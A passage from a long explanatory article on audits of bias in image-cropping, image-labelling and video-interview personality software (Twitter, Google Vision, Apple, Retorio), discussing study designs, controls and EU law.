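Yee and colleagues suggest contrast as the reason. They saw that most of the photographs in the collection had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. The explanation for the reversal has to involve the whole joined picture, because a white man's photograph has the same dark background when the model scores it alone. The lighter face may stand out more when two dark backgrounds and a darker face surround it than it does by itself.

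Yee and colleagues found further evidence in a small side test with Asian faces. The cropper chose Asian faces over white ones 60% of the time and over Black ones 62% of the time, plus or minus 4 points in each case. They point out that the Asian and white people in the photographs had similar skin tones, but the Asian people had darker eyes. This fits a response to dark eyes on light skin better than a preference for light skin alone. However, they had few photographs of Asian people and kept this result out of the main analysis.

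A similar explanation might account for the preference for women. Images of women's heads vary more from point to point than images of men's, perhaps partly because of make-up. The model scored the most eye-catching points higher in photographs of women than in photographs of men, but its median scores did not differ in the same way.

This evidence is only suggestive, as Yee and colleagues acknowledge. They judged the backgrounds by eye and did not test the same people against both light and dark backgrounds. They also did not check whether the eye-tracking data used to train the model already contained the preference. The highest-scoring point was sometimes on a logo or text, so a group could seem favoured because of what its members wore or stood in front of.

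The same research also shows how much backgrounds can matter. Users had complained that the cropper focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues tested 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and found that at most three crops in each set missed the head. Prabhu and colleagues tested 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, where sponsors' logos covered the backdrop. Twitter's crop focused on the body in 138 of them (41%), with rates from 19% to 79% across albums. In the failures they examined, the highest-scoring point was on a logo or an accessory. Both teams tested the same cropper, but Prabhu and colleagues found the fault more than ten times as often because they chose different photographs. A margin of error that accounts only for the drawing of pairs does not include differences caused by the choice of photographs.

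### Tall strips through three companies' tools

To test for racial bias, Prabhu and colleagues used only portraits with neutral expressions from the Chicago Face Database. Each strip had the same dimensions as the Obama and McConnell picture, including the white block between the faces. The portraits of Obama and McConnell had differed in height, so the auditors gave both faces in each strip the average height, 887 pixels, to remove size as a confounder.

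They made 3,000 strips, 500 for each of the six pairings, and put them through cropping tools from Twitter, Google and Apple. They ran Twitter's published code. Google's tool returned its own crop. For Apple, they took the most eye-catching point according to Apple's model and applied Twitter's cropping rule to it, so those figures describe Apple's model and not necessarily what an Apple product would display. The crops were 0.56 times as high as they were wide, or about 326 pixels high, which left no room for two faces.

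The table gives the number of strips in which each face remained after cropping. The numbers in brackets count the strips in which Google's tool cropped to the white block and showed neither face.

| First face / second face | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man / Black woman | 231 / 269 | 294 / 120 (86) | 161 / 339 |
| Black man / white man | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 (107) | 363 / 137 |
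| Black man / white woman | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 (102) | 389 / 111 |
| Black woman / white man | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 (111) | 385 / 115 |
| Black woman / white woman | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 (111) | 396 / 104 |
| White man / white woman | 149 / 351 | 287 / 119 (94) | 317 / 183 |

When a strip paired a white woman with a Black woman, Twitter's cropper kept the white woman 409 times and the Black woman 91 times. Across all four mixed-race pairings, it kept the white face in 1,395 of 2,000 strips, or 70%. Apple's and Google's tools chose Black faces more often, with Apple's model picking the Black face in 1,533 of the 2,000 strips and Google's tool showing 969 Black faces and 600 white ones.

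Computer Vision News (2022) quotes Abeba Birhane, one of the three auditors, as saying that both Apple's and Twitter's algorithms preferred white faces. The published counts for Apple show the reverse in all four mixed-race pairings. The counts are more detailed than an interview remark and are probably the better guide, but anyone who wants to rely on the Apple result should rerun the test first.

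### The order of the faces

The position of the faces in the strips may also have affected the results. In the paper's notation, the first group in each pairing is at the top of the strip. Prabhu and colleagues call the pairings "ordered pairs" and do not describe swapping the two faces. If they built every strip this way, the Black face was on top in all 2,000 mixed-race strips, and a tool that favoured the top of a picture would have seemed to favour Black faces.

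Google's column looks suspicious in this respect. The first face won all six comparisons, including the two between people of the same race. Twitter's cropper picked the second face in five of the six, and Apple's model picked the first face in five.

The published counts allow comparisons with the positions held fixed. Twitter's crop kept a white man in first place over a white woman in second in 149 strips, but kept a Black man over her in only 52. With a Black man in first place, the crop kept a white woman in second 448 times and a Black woman 269 times. Only one person's race changes within each comparison, so a simple bonus for the top or bottom position cannot explain the difference.

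Apple's model passes the same check in the opposite direction. It kept a Black man 389 times and a white man 317 times when each was paired with a white woman. It kept a Black woman 339 times and a white woman 111 times when each was paired with a Black man.

Google's preference mostly disappears. Its tool kept a Black man 299 times and a white man 287 times when each was paired with a white woman. It kept a Black woman 120 times and a white woman 99 times when each was paired with a Black man. Both differences are small enough to be chance. So the audit gives good evidence that, on these strips, Twitter's cropper favoured white faces and Apple's model favoured Black ones, but Google's tool may mainly have favoured the top of the picture.

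Twitter's researchers don't say which group's photograph went on the left in their 10,000 pairs, so the same doubt applies to their figures. The company's earlier, smaller test put the photographs in random order, a simple precaution that keeps position from correlating with race.

### Why the gaps differ in size

The two studies of Twitter's cropper found preferences in the same direction wherever they made the same comparison, but the sizes of those preferences differed widely. The cropper favored white women over Black women 57% of the time in Twitter's study and 82% in the audit. It favored white women over Black men 63.5% of the time in Twitter's study and 90% in the audit.

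This does not necessarily mean that the cropper was more biased on the audit's pictures. A group's winning percentage depends on its average score advantage and on how much scores vary for other reasons. Celebrity photographs differ in pose, lighting, clothes and background, and these differences decide many pairs regardless of who is in them. Standardised portraits have much less of that variation, so a small average advantage can decide nearly every pair.

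If the chance variation in scores follows a bell curve, an average advantage that wins 57% of pairs among varied photographs would win 82% if that variation were about five times smaller. Because the cropper uses only the single highest-scoring point, even a narrow lead counts as a complete win. Twitter's 57% is probably closer to what happened with the photographs people posted, though celebrities' pictures are not typical of those either. The audit's test is better at detecting a preference, but its 82% is a poor estimate of how often that preference affected anyone.

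### White backgrounds and the conflicting results

Yee and colleagues knew of Prabhu's 92 pairs and thought that contrast explained the results. The people in Prabhu's pictures were on a plain white background, against which dark skin stands out. The researchers wrote in a footnote that the preference had therefore flipped, "as expected", towards Black faces.

The later audit does not fit this explanation. It used the same database and put a large white block between the faces, and Twitter's cropper still favoured white faces. If white surroundings were enough to reverse the preference, the audit should have found a preference for Black faces too.

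Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict. In the audit, Twitter's software kept the Black face in 30% of the mixed-race strips. If that were the true rate, the software would keep 52 or more Black faces in a test of 92 pairs less than once in a million tries. The result also depends on how many men and women were in the 92 pairs, since the software kept Black women and white men almost equally often when the audit paired them. But even if all 92 pairs had been men, for whom the audit's rate was 41%, the software would keep 52 or more Black faces only about once in 400 tries.

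That leaves the way the pictures were made and tested. Prabhu's first test used the live service, while the audit used published code with one fixed crop shape. The audit's strips copied the unusual proportions of the Obama and McConnell picture. Gizmodo's account of the first test does not give the proportions of its pictures, so they may or may not have matched. Twitter's study joined photographs side by side instead of one above the other, but this probably matters less, because Yee and colleagues looked at several pictures joined vertically and found a negligible difference in scores.

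The conflict is consistent with a warning from Prabhu and colleagues that small changes in proportions, lighting or background could move the results either way. They call the cropping software "incredibly brittle" and say that their main contribution is the method of testing, not the particular rates. They also expect such rates to stop being informative if companies start tuning their software to them.

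Contrast may still be part of the explanation. White surroundings could help darker faces somewhat, but something else in the audit's strips, such as dark eyes on light skin, could outweigh that effect. The audit does rule out the simple explanation that the cropper favours white faces on dark backgrounds and Black faces on light ones. None of the three studies ran a direct test, which would put every pair from one set of portraits on black, grey and white backgrounds in turn, show each version in both orders and keep the proportions fixed.

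### Race labels and measured features

Even a stable gap between people labelled Black and people labelled white would not show which feature the model responds to. Yee and colleagues had hoped to use a set of faces labelled by skin tone, but WIRED reports that licensing problems prevented it. They instead grouped people by recorded ancestry, and they note that people with the same ancestry can look very different.

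The Chicago Face Database includes physical measurements such as the width and length of the nose. *Future research directions*, a page of notes that accompanies the audit, suggests that these measurements might predict the crops better than self-reported race does. The audit did not test this. If the suggestion is right, the racial gap would still be real for the people affected, but it would come from features that differ on average between groups and also vary a great deal within them.

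Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measured both how light or dark the skin in a picture was and where its hue lay between red and yellow. When they broke down the results of saliency-based cropping by these two measures, they found bias by hue as well as by lightness. Sorting faces only into light and dark would hide the bias by hue, and could make a difference that partly comes from hue look as if it came from lightness alone.

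### Why Twitter dropped the crop

Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021, two months before it published the study. On 5 May it stopped cropping single photographs of ordinary proportions in its phone apps and began showing users how a picture would look before they posted it. Later that month, WIRED reported that Twitter now cropped very tall or wide pictures to the centre, and still used the saliency model on its website and for tweets with several images. In November Twitter stopped cropping previews on its website too. Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021) notes that some images were still cropped, for instance when another site embedded a tweet.

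The main reason for the change was that automatic cropping kept people from deciding how to present themselves, not the measured gap. In the post that announced the study's results, Twitter said this would have concerned it even if the model had shown perfect equality between groups, and concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". Davis, the chief design officer, had already written during the September weekend that Twitter should stop cropping pictures altogether, according to VentureBeat.

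Yee and colleagues develop the argument with an imagined photograph of two people, one with darker skin than the other. If the caption is about software engineers, cropping out the darker-skinned person does harm by removing them from a flattering picture, but if it is about criminals, the harm comes from keeping only that person. The model's input includes neither the caption nor the history that gives the crop its meaning. Demographic parity can't detect the problem either, because it measures only how often each group is chosen, not what the picture is about. A cropper could choose each group half the time and still make the harmful choice in both cases.

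They compared several replacements. Choosing randomly among the high-scoring points could crop the same photograph differently each time. Averaging the points could place the crop between two faces and show neither, much as Google's tool did with the white block. Letting users pick the centre of the crop would give them full control but add a step for every picture. Showing the whole photograph needs no model and no extra step, but its main drawback is that very tall or wide pictures become small and hard to read.

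## Painting over skin in tests of Google Vision

The three large cropping studies compared photographs of different people. In April 2020, a few months before the argument over Twitter's crops, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch instead edited a single photograph. When it covered a dark-skinned hand with a light colour, Google Vision no longer labelled the object in the hand as a gun.

The software was Google Vision Cloud, an online service that can give a picture several labels for its contents, each with a confidence score. The object was an infrared thermometer of the kind people point at a forehead to check for fever. Many of these have a handle and a barrel like a pistol's, and software sometimes mislabels them as pistols. AlgorithmWatch's results raised the question of whether that mistake depended on the colour of the hand holding the thermometer.

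### Two photographs, then one

AlgorithmWatch made two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, describes the one that used two photographs. Google Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". In the other comparison, AlgorithmWatch painted over skin with a coloured overlay. Youn (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Diskriminierung*, slides for a German data-protection event, lists this test separately and gives the overlay's colour as salmon.

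| Comparison | Label with dark skin | Label with light skin or overlay | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | "Gun" | "Electronic device" | The person, and probably the grip, angle and setting |
| One photograph, with and without the overlay | "Gun" | "Monocular" or "tool" | The colour of the hand, and anything else the overlay changed |

Accounts differ on which label Google Vision returned after the overlay. Youn reports "monocular", while Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, reports "tool". Both could be right, since the service returns more than one label.

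The comparison of two photographs has the same weakness as the HP webcam video, but it was a good reason to run the overlay test, which is much better evidence.

### What the overlay kept and what it added

The overlay did not change the thermometer, the grip, the camera angle, the framing or the background. None of these can explain the change in label on its own, though some may have contributed in combination with the overlay.

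Besides lightening skin, a flat overlay replaces the many shades of a real hand with one colour and hides creases, knuckles and shadows. These effects grow stronger as the overlay becomes more opaque. It can also leave a hard edge where the paint stops. A model that has learned to recognise guns partly from the fingers wrapped around them might lose that clue. The paint also changes the contrast between the hand and the thermometer. A dark hand can merge with a dark handle into a single pistol-like shape, which a pale hand would break up. Skin colour would then still matter, but through contrast, much as it may have in Twitter's cropper.

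AlgorithmWatch could have distinguished between these explanations with two more edits to the same photograph. One would be an equally flat overlay in dark brown. The other would be a placebo edit, with a salmon patch of the same size on the background.

| Edit | If the lightness of the hand matters | If any flat paint on the hand matters | If any painted patch matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon on the hand | "Gun" disappears | "Gun" disappears | "Gun" disappears |
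| Dark brown on the hand | "Gun" stays | "Gun" disappears | "Gun" disappears |
| Salmon on the background | "Gun" stays | "Gun" stays | "Gun" disappears |

All three explanations predict AlgorithmWatch's result. A pale green overlay would have been useful too, since it would lighten the hand without making it look like light skin.

These controls matter more than usual here because the starting picture already had an odd label. Suppose Google Vision labels 5% of thermometer pictures "gun" whatever the skin colour, and that a heavily edited picture has the same 5% chance of getting that label, whatever its label was before. A tester who starts with a picture labelled "gun" will then see the label disappear 95% of the time, whatever colour the paint is. Real edits are unlikely to have so large an effect, but a small change may be enough to remove a borderline label.

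Darkening a light-skinned hand instead avoids most of this problem. If "gun" then appears, reshuffling is a poor explanation, because under the same assumptions it would produce that result only 5% of the time.

### Whether Google's reply fits the result

Tracy Frey, then Google's director of product strategy and operations, told AlgorithmWatch that the result was "unacceptable" and that it was important to recognise its connection with racism. She apologised for any harm. She said Google's investigation had found some objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", but "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Google had adjusted the confidence scores to make the service's firearm labels more accurate.

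This reply and the overlay result can both be true, because a service can make the same mistake for both groups at different rates. For example, it might be tested on 1,000 pictures of light-skinned people holding harmless objects and 1,000 similar pictures of dark-skinned people. If it wrongly labels the object as a gun in 10 of the first set and 40 of the second, it makes the mistake for both groups, but four times as often for dark-skinned people.

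Frey's statement that Google found no evidence of systemic bias goes further, but its value depends on how thorough Google's check was. If the true error rates were 1% for one group and 4% for the other, a check on 100 pictures from each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in ten. Readers would need the number of pictures and the error rate for each skin tone to judge whether Google's check was more likely to detect a difference.

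Google may also have checked thoroughly and been right. Dark skin could raise the score for "gun" against one background and lower it against another, so that the effects cancel out over many pictures. AlgorithmWatch's overlay would then have shown a real effect of colour in one photograph, but not a general bias. One photograph is not enough to tell which possibility is true.

### What a stricter cut-off hides

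Kayser-Bril later wrote that Google Vision now displays "gun" only when its confidence is very high. Youn says the service had returned no weapon label since 6 April, presumably for the thermometer pictures. A stricter cut-off would explain both statements.

Some invented scores illustrate the effect of raising the cut-off. Suppose the thermometer scores 0.61 for "gun" in the dark hand and 0.45 under the light overlay. With a cut-off of 0.50, only the image with the dark hand gets the label. With a cut-off of 0.80, neither does, but the gap of 0.16 remains. An electric drill, which looks more like a pistol, might score 0.86 in a dark hand and 0.70 in a light one, so at the higher cut-off it would be labelled "gun" only in the dark hand. A half-hidden real pistol might score 0.90 in a dark hand and 0.74 in a light one, so the service would miss it only in the light hand.

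Raising the cut-off still helps people who would otherwise face a false alarm. OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) records that a different system mistook a bag of chips for a firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore, and police handcuffed and searched the student, Taki Allen. The case shows how much harm a single wrong label can do, but it can't show whether skin colour played a part because there is no comparison picture.

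Some companies that sell image analysis to the police have argued that their products cannot discriminate by skin tone. In *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, Kayser-Bril quotes a spokesperson for BriefCam, whose software police forces use from Warsaw to Roubaix, as saying that it could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. The thermometer test is a good answer to this argument, because Google Vision did not need a variable for skin tone when the colour of the hand was already in the pixels. None of the vendors or cities that AlgorithmWatch contacted had checked whether their systems gave equal results for everyone.

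### Cartoon characters labelled as animals

AlgorithmWatch used overlays again after Roy A., a Berlin lawyer who campaigns against discrimination, reported that his iPhone 8 had filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". The testers slightly modified one of these pictures. Apple's software labelled both versions "People", but it also labelled the original, in which the characters had darker skin, "Animal".

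The testers then put both versions through Google Vision. It labelled the darker-skinned characters "Mammal" but not the others, while labels such as "Human Body" were similar for both. Humans are mammals, but Kayser-Bril quickly searched Google Images and found that Google used the label only for animals. The testers also tested other cartoon characters, and in most cases a dark overlay on the skin was enough for Google Vision to label the character an animal instead of a human.

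This is stronger evidence than the thermometer test because the testers used several characters, and because the edit produced the offensive label instead of removing it, which a random disturbance is less likely to do. Cartoons also suit overlays better than photographs do, because a cartoon character's skin is often already a flat colour inside a drawn outline. Repainting it therefore destroys little texture and adds no unusual edge.

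Dark paint can still hide the black lines that form a cartoon's eyes and mouth, and the software may be less likely to classify a figure as human without a clear face. The software may also have learned to distinguish cartoon people from cartoon animals that stand upright and wear clothes partly by colour. If so, green or blue skin might produce "Mammal" just as brown skin does. The system would still be biased, because it would be treating pale skin as a mark of being human, but the problem would be that it recognises too narrow a range of people, rather than that it specifically associates dark skin with animals. Because the test used drawings, it provides little evidence of how often Google Vision makes this mistake with photographs of people.

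One of Kayser-Bril's colleagues, who is white, said that her children had also been labelled "Animal". Apple's software could therefore make this mistake with people who do not have dark skin, and Roy A.'s pictures alone could not show that it did so more often with Black people. Kayser-Bril calls the phone's labelling erratic and suggests that the device's limited computing power may be the reason. The children's case does not invalidate the edited comparison, in which the label changed with the skin, but it makes counting errors in both groups more important.

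Equal error rates would still not mean equal harm. Kayser-Bril points out that racist scholars of the 18th and 19th centuries placed non-white people closer to animals, so applying the label to a Black person repeats an old insult.

Frey, by then a director for responsible AI at Google, again called the result "unacceptable" and said several teams were investigating. This time she explained that models learn from data collected in the real world and may pick up or even amplify its biases. Apple did not answer AlgorithmWatch's questions.

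An overlay test can't identify the cause. Kayser-Bril suggests that the training pictures may have included few Black people, that the workers who labelled the pictures may have used racist labels on purpose, or that the engineers may not have optimised the models for fairness. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, told AlgorithmWatch that most false associations in such systems probably come from the training data. The workers who label the pictures earn a few cents per task and have good reason to work fast and meet their clients' expectations.

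### Testing a service that changes

AlgorithmWatch ran the overlay test on 3 April 2020. Google had changed the service by 6 April, so when the article came out on 7 April, readers who uploaded the same pictures could no longer get the same labels. Twitter's users could test its cropper much more easily, because the company left it running for months and published the code.

A rerun that no longer produces the label "gun" is hard to interpret. Google may have retrained the model so that skin colour has less effect, or it may only have raised the cut-off. A sceptical reader could even take the missing label as a sign that AlgorithmWatch got it wrong. So a quick fix can protect users while removing the public evidence of the fault.

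Google Photos is the best-known example. After the gorilla labels of 2015, Google stopped the app from labelling anything a gorilla. A 2023 New York Times report, carried in the AI Incident Database, found the block still in place. Kayser-Bril concludes from this and the thermometer case that Google has not dealt with the root cause. That is plausible, but blocking a label hides any improvement in the model as well as any remaining fault.

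The block did not cover all of Google's products. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, Cloud Vision, the service used in the thermometer test, could still identify gorillas and chimpanzees. A tester who writes only that "Google" no longer uses the label would be wrong.

Labels also change for reasons unrelated to a particular complaint. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* reported that in February 2020 Google replaced "man" and "woman" with neutral labels such as "person". Someone who tested an original picture before the change and an edited copy after it might have thought the edit had removed the "woman" label.

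Testers should run both versions of a picture within minutes of each other and record the date, time, product, version and settings. They should save the full response with every label and score, because a screenshot of the top label cannot show whether "gun" fell from 0.61 to 0.49 or to nearly zero. They should also keep the exact image files, the colour and opacity of the overlay, and the results for every picture they tried, including the uninteresting ones. Running a fixed set of unrelated pictures on the same day lets later testers tell whether the whole service has changed.

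Testers should finish their control edits and ask someone independent to repeat the test before they contact the company for comment. Once the company has changed the service, nobody outside it can try the brown overlay on the old version.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the thermometer or cartoon tests on Google Vision since the start of 2025. Uploading the old thermometer picture again would show little more than whether the service still labels it "gun". A more useful rerun would put increasingly gun-like objects in the same hand, from a thermometer to a drill to a toy pistol, and find which object first gets the label "gun" for each skin colour. The test of Apple's system may be easier to repeat in its original form, because the company says the labelling takes place entirely on the phone. An iPhone 8 that nobody has updated since the test should still run the same model.

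## Glasses, headscarves and bookshelves in video-interview software

In February 2021 Bayerischer Rundfunk, the public broadcaster of the German state of Bavaria, published a test of video-interview software from Retorio, a start-up in Munich. The software drew up personality profiles of job applicants from their voice, speech, gestures and facial expressions in short recorded interviews. Each profile gave scores for the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and unstable moods).

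Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a handbook for journalists, describes two experiments that used several hundred clips in total. In the first, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, using the same words and style each time. In the second, video producers edited recordings of a diverse group of people. Both experiments aimed to change one factor at a time.

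Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* and Quartz reported the main results:

| Change | Person in the clip | Method | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Filming again | Conscientiousness fell by nearly 10 points |
| Headscarf | The same actress | Filming again | Openness and conscientiousness rose, neuroticism fell |
| Bookshelf or art behind the speaker | Asian man | Editing | Conscientiousness rose, neuroticism fell |
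| Darker picture | Black woman | Editing | Four of the five scores fell |

According to Inverse, the darkened clip made the woman seem less agreeable and more neurotic. If Quartz is also right that four scores fell, neuroticism must have been the one that rose. Quartz reports that the actors repeated the interview even when only the background changed, whereas the handbook says the background was edited. The handbook is more likely to be right about the bookshelf, because Inverse's picture caption calls it a fake background.

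Retorio advertised an analysis of voice and speech, but Inverse reports that changes to the sound had little effect. If the producers saved and uploaded the clips with altered sound in the same way as the others, then processing and resubmitting a file did not change the scores much by itself, which makes it a less likely explanation for the bookshelf result.

### Filming again and editing one recording

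When the actress put on glasses and repeated her answer, her pauses, blinks, head movements and tone of voice would also have changed slightly, because nobody can repeat a performance exactly. Retorio's software used such details, so a slightly flatter second performance could have lowered the score. An actress who knows she will wear a headscarf in the next take may also act a little differently without meaning to.

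Editing a single recording avoids this problem. The man in front of the bookshelf was filmed once, so both clips contain the same words, blinks and gestures. Any difference in score must come from the edit, unless the software scores the same file differently each time. The tester can check for that by uploading one file twice.

Cutting a speaker out of the original background can clip the hair or leave a bright edge around the shoulders, so the fairest comparison would use the same tool to make both versions, one with a plain wall and one with a bookshelf.

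Filming again is sometimes better than editing, because real glasses reflect light and partly hide the eyes in ways that a pasted pair may not. Similarly, a camera in a dim room adjusts its exposure and records a grainier picture, which darkening a finished clip does not reproduce. Editing isolates the effect of a change more cleanly, but the edited file may not resemble what an applicant would send in.

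### Measuring the variation between takes

Repeated takes in the same outfit show how much the score moves when only the performance varies. The tester can then compare the effect of the glasses with that variation. Suppose the scores for repeated takes have a standard deviation of s. With n takes in each of two outfits, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2/n).

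If s is 5 points and the actress records one take with glasses and one without, the standard error of the difference is about 7.1 points. Even if glasses had no effect, a gap of 10 points or more would arise by chance about 16% of the time. With five takes of each, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 tries. If s is only 2 points, a 10-point gap in a single pair of takes is already strong evidence of an effect. Quartz reports the drop of nearly 10 points but not how much scores vary between repeat takes, so the figure is hard to judge.

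If the actress films five takes without glasses and then five with them, practice or tiredness could produce the difference. Alternating the outfits or randomizing their order prevents this.

A tester who tries many outfits is more likely to find a large difference by chance. Ten outfits and five traits give 50 comparisons with the plain outfit, and two or three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if clothing had no effect. The tester can check surprising results by filming those outfits again.

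Some products can give the same input different scores. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* examined in 2026 whether recruitment software gave identical CVs the same score. One vendor, Talenteria (2026), replied that AI evaluation of such material "may involve some variability" and that its product had changed since the test.

A stable score can still be wrong. The journalist Hilke Schellmann tested another company's product, Curious Thing, for MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*. She answered its telephone interview by reading an encyclopedia article aloud in German. The software rated her English 6 out of 9, and gave the same score when she repeated the interview.

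### From a bookshelf to a gap between groups

A bookshelf is very weak evidence of whether someone would do a job well, and one added by editing is no evidence at all, because the man's answers and behaviour were the same with and without it. A personality score that rises when an editor adds books is therefore measuring something other than personality. Applicants could also exploit the fault by choosing a different virtual background.

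Because the software's scores are sensitive to glasses and rooms, either can confound any comparison of two applicants. If an applicant with glasses scores 10 points lower for conscientiousness than one without, the glasses alone could explain the gap.

Background objects can also create score gaps between groups. Suppose a bookshelf adds 10 points, and one is visible behind 60% of applicants in one group but only 30% in another. The first group will score 3 points higher on average, even if the software ignores everything about the people themselves. This would put the second group at a disadvantage, but the remedy would be to remove the background, not to change how the model treats faces.

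Clothing is harder to separate from group membership, because some of it is strongly linked to religion or gender. Software that responds to a headscarf treats applicants differently according to a visible religious practice, whether the scores rise or fall. The actress in the headscarf got better scores on three traits, so this result does not suggest simple prejudice against Muslim women.

Bayerischer Rundfunk's handbook describes another test of how clothing affects ratings. The broadcaster's reporters put more than 3,000 pictures through four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive an image is, and pictures of women more often got the higher ratings. The reporter Maximilian Osenstätter then stood bare-chested in front of a camera, and two of the four services gave the video a low rating. When he put on a black bra, which covered more skin, those two rated the video very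 suggestive. Since he was the same man throughout, the bra very likely caused the change. Part of the gap between women and men in such services may therefore come from how they rate women's clothes.

Inverse saw hints of racial bias in the darkened clip, but the test changed the brightness of the picture, not the woman's race. Only a crossed design, with equally darkened clips of white applicants, could show whether darkening lowers Black applicants' scores more. Even if everyone's scores fell equally, the software would penalise people with poor lighting or cheap cameras.

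Kühne writes in *Data Journalism & Algorithmic Accountability*, a set of slides from the broadcaster, that small changes in the video setup can significantly affect the predicted profile. The bookshelf result supports that claim well, but it does not show how often such changes would alter an employer's decision.

### Retorio's defence

Retorio replied that its software took such factors into account "just like in a normal job interview". Human interviewers do take them into account, but *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants* (Basch, Roulin and colleagues, 2024) called the influence of an applicant's surroundings a source of bias. For *Headscarf and job recruitment* (2018), Leckcivilize and Straub ran a paired test in which participants chose candidates from comparable CVs with different photographs. They also treated an effect of the headscarf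 as possible discrimination rather than good judgement.

The defence would be stronger if these features predicted performance at work. An applicant who arranges a tidy, well-lit background may have prepared more carefully, and preparation matters in many jobs. But preparation does not explain why glasses should lower a conscientiousness score, since people mostly wear them to see. And once applicants know that a bookshelf helps, it no longer shows which of them are careful.

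Retorio also sold its software as an improvement on human judgement. In *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send out, Retorio promises an "unbiased assessment" and compares the software to a colleague who is "not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". The letter does not mention glasses or furniture, so the test did not directly disprove it. But Retorio offered the software as a way to correct interviewers' prejudices, so it cannot excuse the software's faults by pointing out that interviewers share them.

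The fault probably comes from recruiters' ratings. Another letter, Retorio's *Template interal Employees*, says that the software lets an employer see applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". If the model was trained on many people's ratings, it would tend to reproduce their shared reactions. Suppose recruiters mark down people with glasses by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between recruiters. Averaging the ratings of 1,000 recruiters would reduce the random part to about 0.3 points but leave the shared 5-point penalty. A model trained this way could predict recruiters' opinions accurately and still be a poor guide to personality.

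Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger told MIT Technology Review that he did not know the details of the journalists' methods, but that the software was "an assisting tool" and "not an automatic filter", and that employers used it alongside human judgement. One user, Mark Gray of the Danish property company Proper, said he treated its evaluation as one of many data points and invited most candidates to take the Retorio interview regardless of how they had done in the first call.

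A wrong score does less damage when it is used that way. But Retorio describes its product as a tool for pre-screening, when employers decide which candidates to look at more closely. A recruiter can't correct for the bookshelf without knowing that it affects the score, and a profile that lists five traits doesn't show this.

### The Personality Machine

In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) studied how Retorio, myInterview and HireVue advertised their products, searching the companies' websites and white papers for passages on bias, diversity, race and gender. Their objection is broader. They argue that a company cannot strip race and gender from a candidate's data as if they were separate attributes, because they shape how people read a face, a voice or a manner of speaking. They also argue that such software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it claims to find,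 rather than discovering an applicant's character.

They did not test the software, and they chose Retorio partly because of the Bavarian findings, so their paper is not independent confirmation. It does help explain why Retorio could believe its product was fair. The company said it compared average Big Five scores between groups, such as men and women or people of different skin colours, and would adjust its data if it found significant differences. This check can miss the bookshelf effect. If both groups in the company's data had bookshelves equally often, their averages would match, but a gap could still appear among real applicants whose rooms differed.

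The two researchers also worked with computer science students at Cambridge on a public demonstration, the Personality Machine. According to the university, changes in facial expression, clothing, lighting and background produce very different personality readings. Visitors can therefore try in minutes the kind of test for which the broadcaster used several hundred clips. But changing expression or clothes requires a new take, so the demonstration has the same weakness as the test with the actress's outfits.

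The university goes too far in presenting the tool as debunking the commercial products. Euan Ong, one of the students, called it "a toy version" of the models they believed companies were using. The tool shows that a model trained to predict personality from pictures can pick up accidental links, for instance with brightness, but not that any particular product has done so. The evidence about Retorio comes from direct tests of that product.

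### What European law provides

Recorded interviews have since become common, and Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Providers will have to examine their training data for possible bias, reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness, and ensure that people can oversee the system. They could check robustness inexpensively with edited clips like the one with the bookshelf.

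These duties do not apply to systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace from biometric data, which has medical and safety exceptions, already applies. A conscientiousness score is not an emotion, so the ban does not clearly cover personality software, but it could affect a product that infers emotions to produce the score.

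The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Hohenberger's distinction between an assisting tool and an automatic filter therefore matters legally, but software described as an assistant may still fall under the restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

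## Changing skin colour alone in tests of gender classifiers

Changing only the colour of a person's face is harder than adding a bookshelf behind them in a video. Several teams tried to do it in tests of gender classifiers, programs that label a face "female" or "male", to explain the results of *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018).

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were:

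| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
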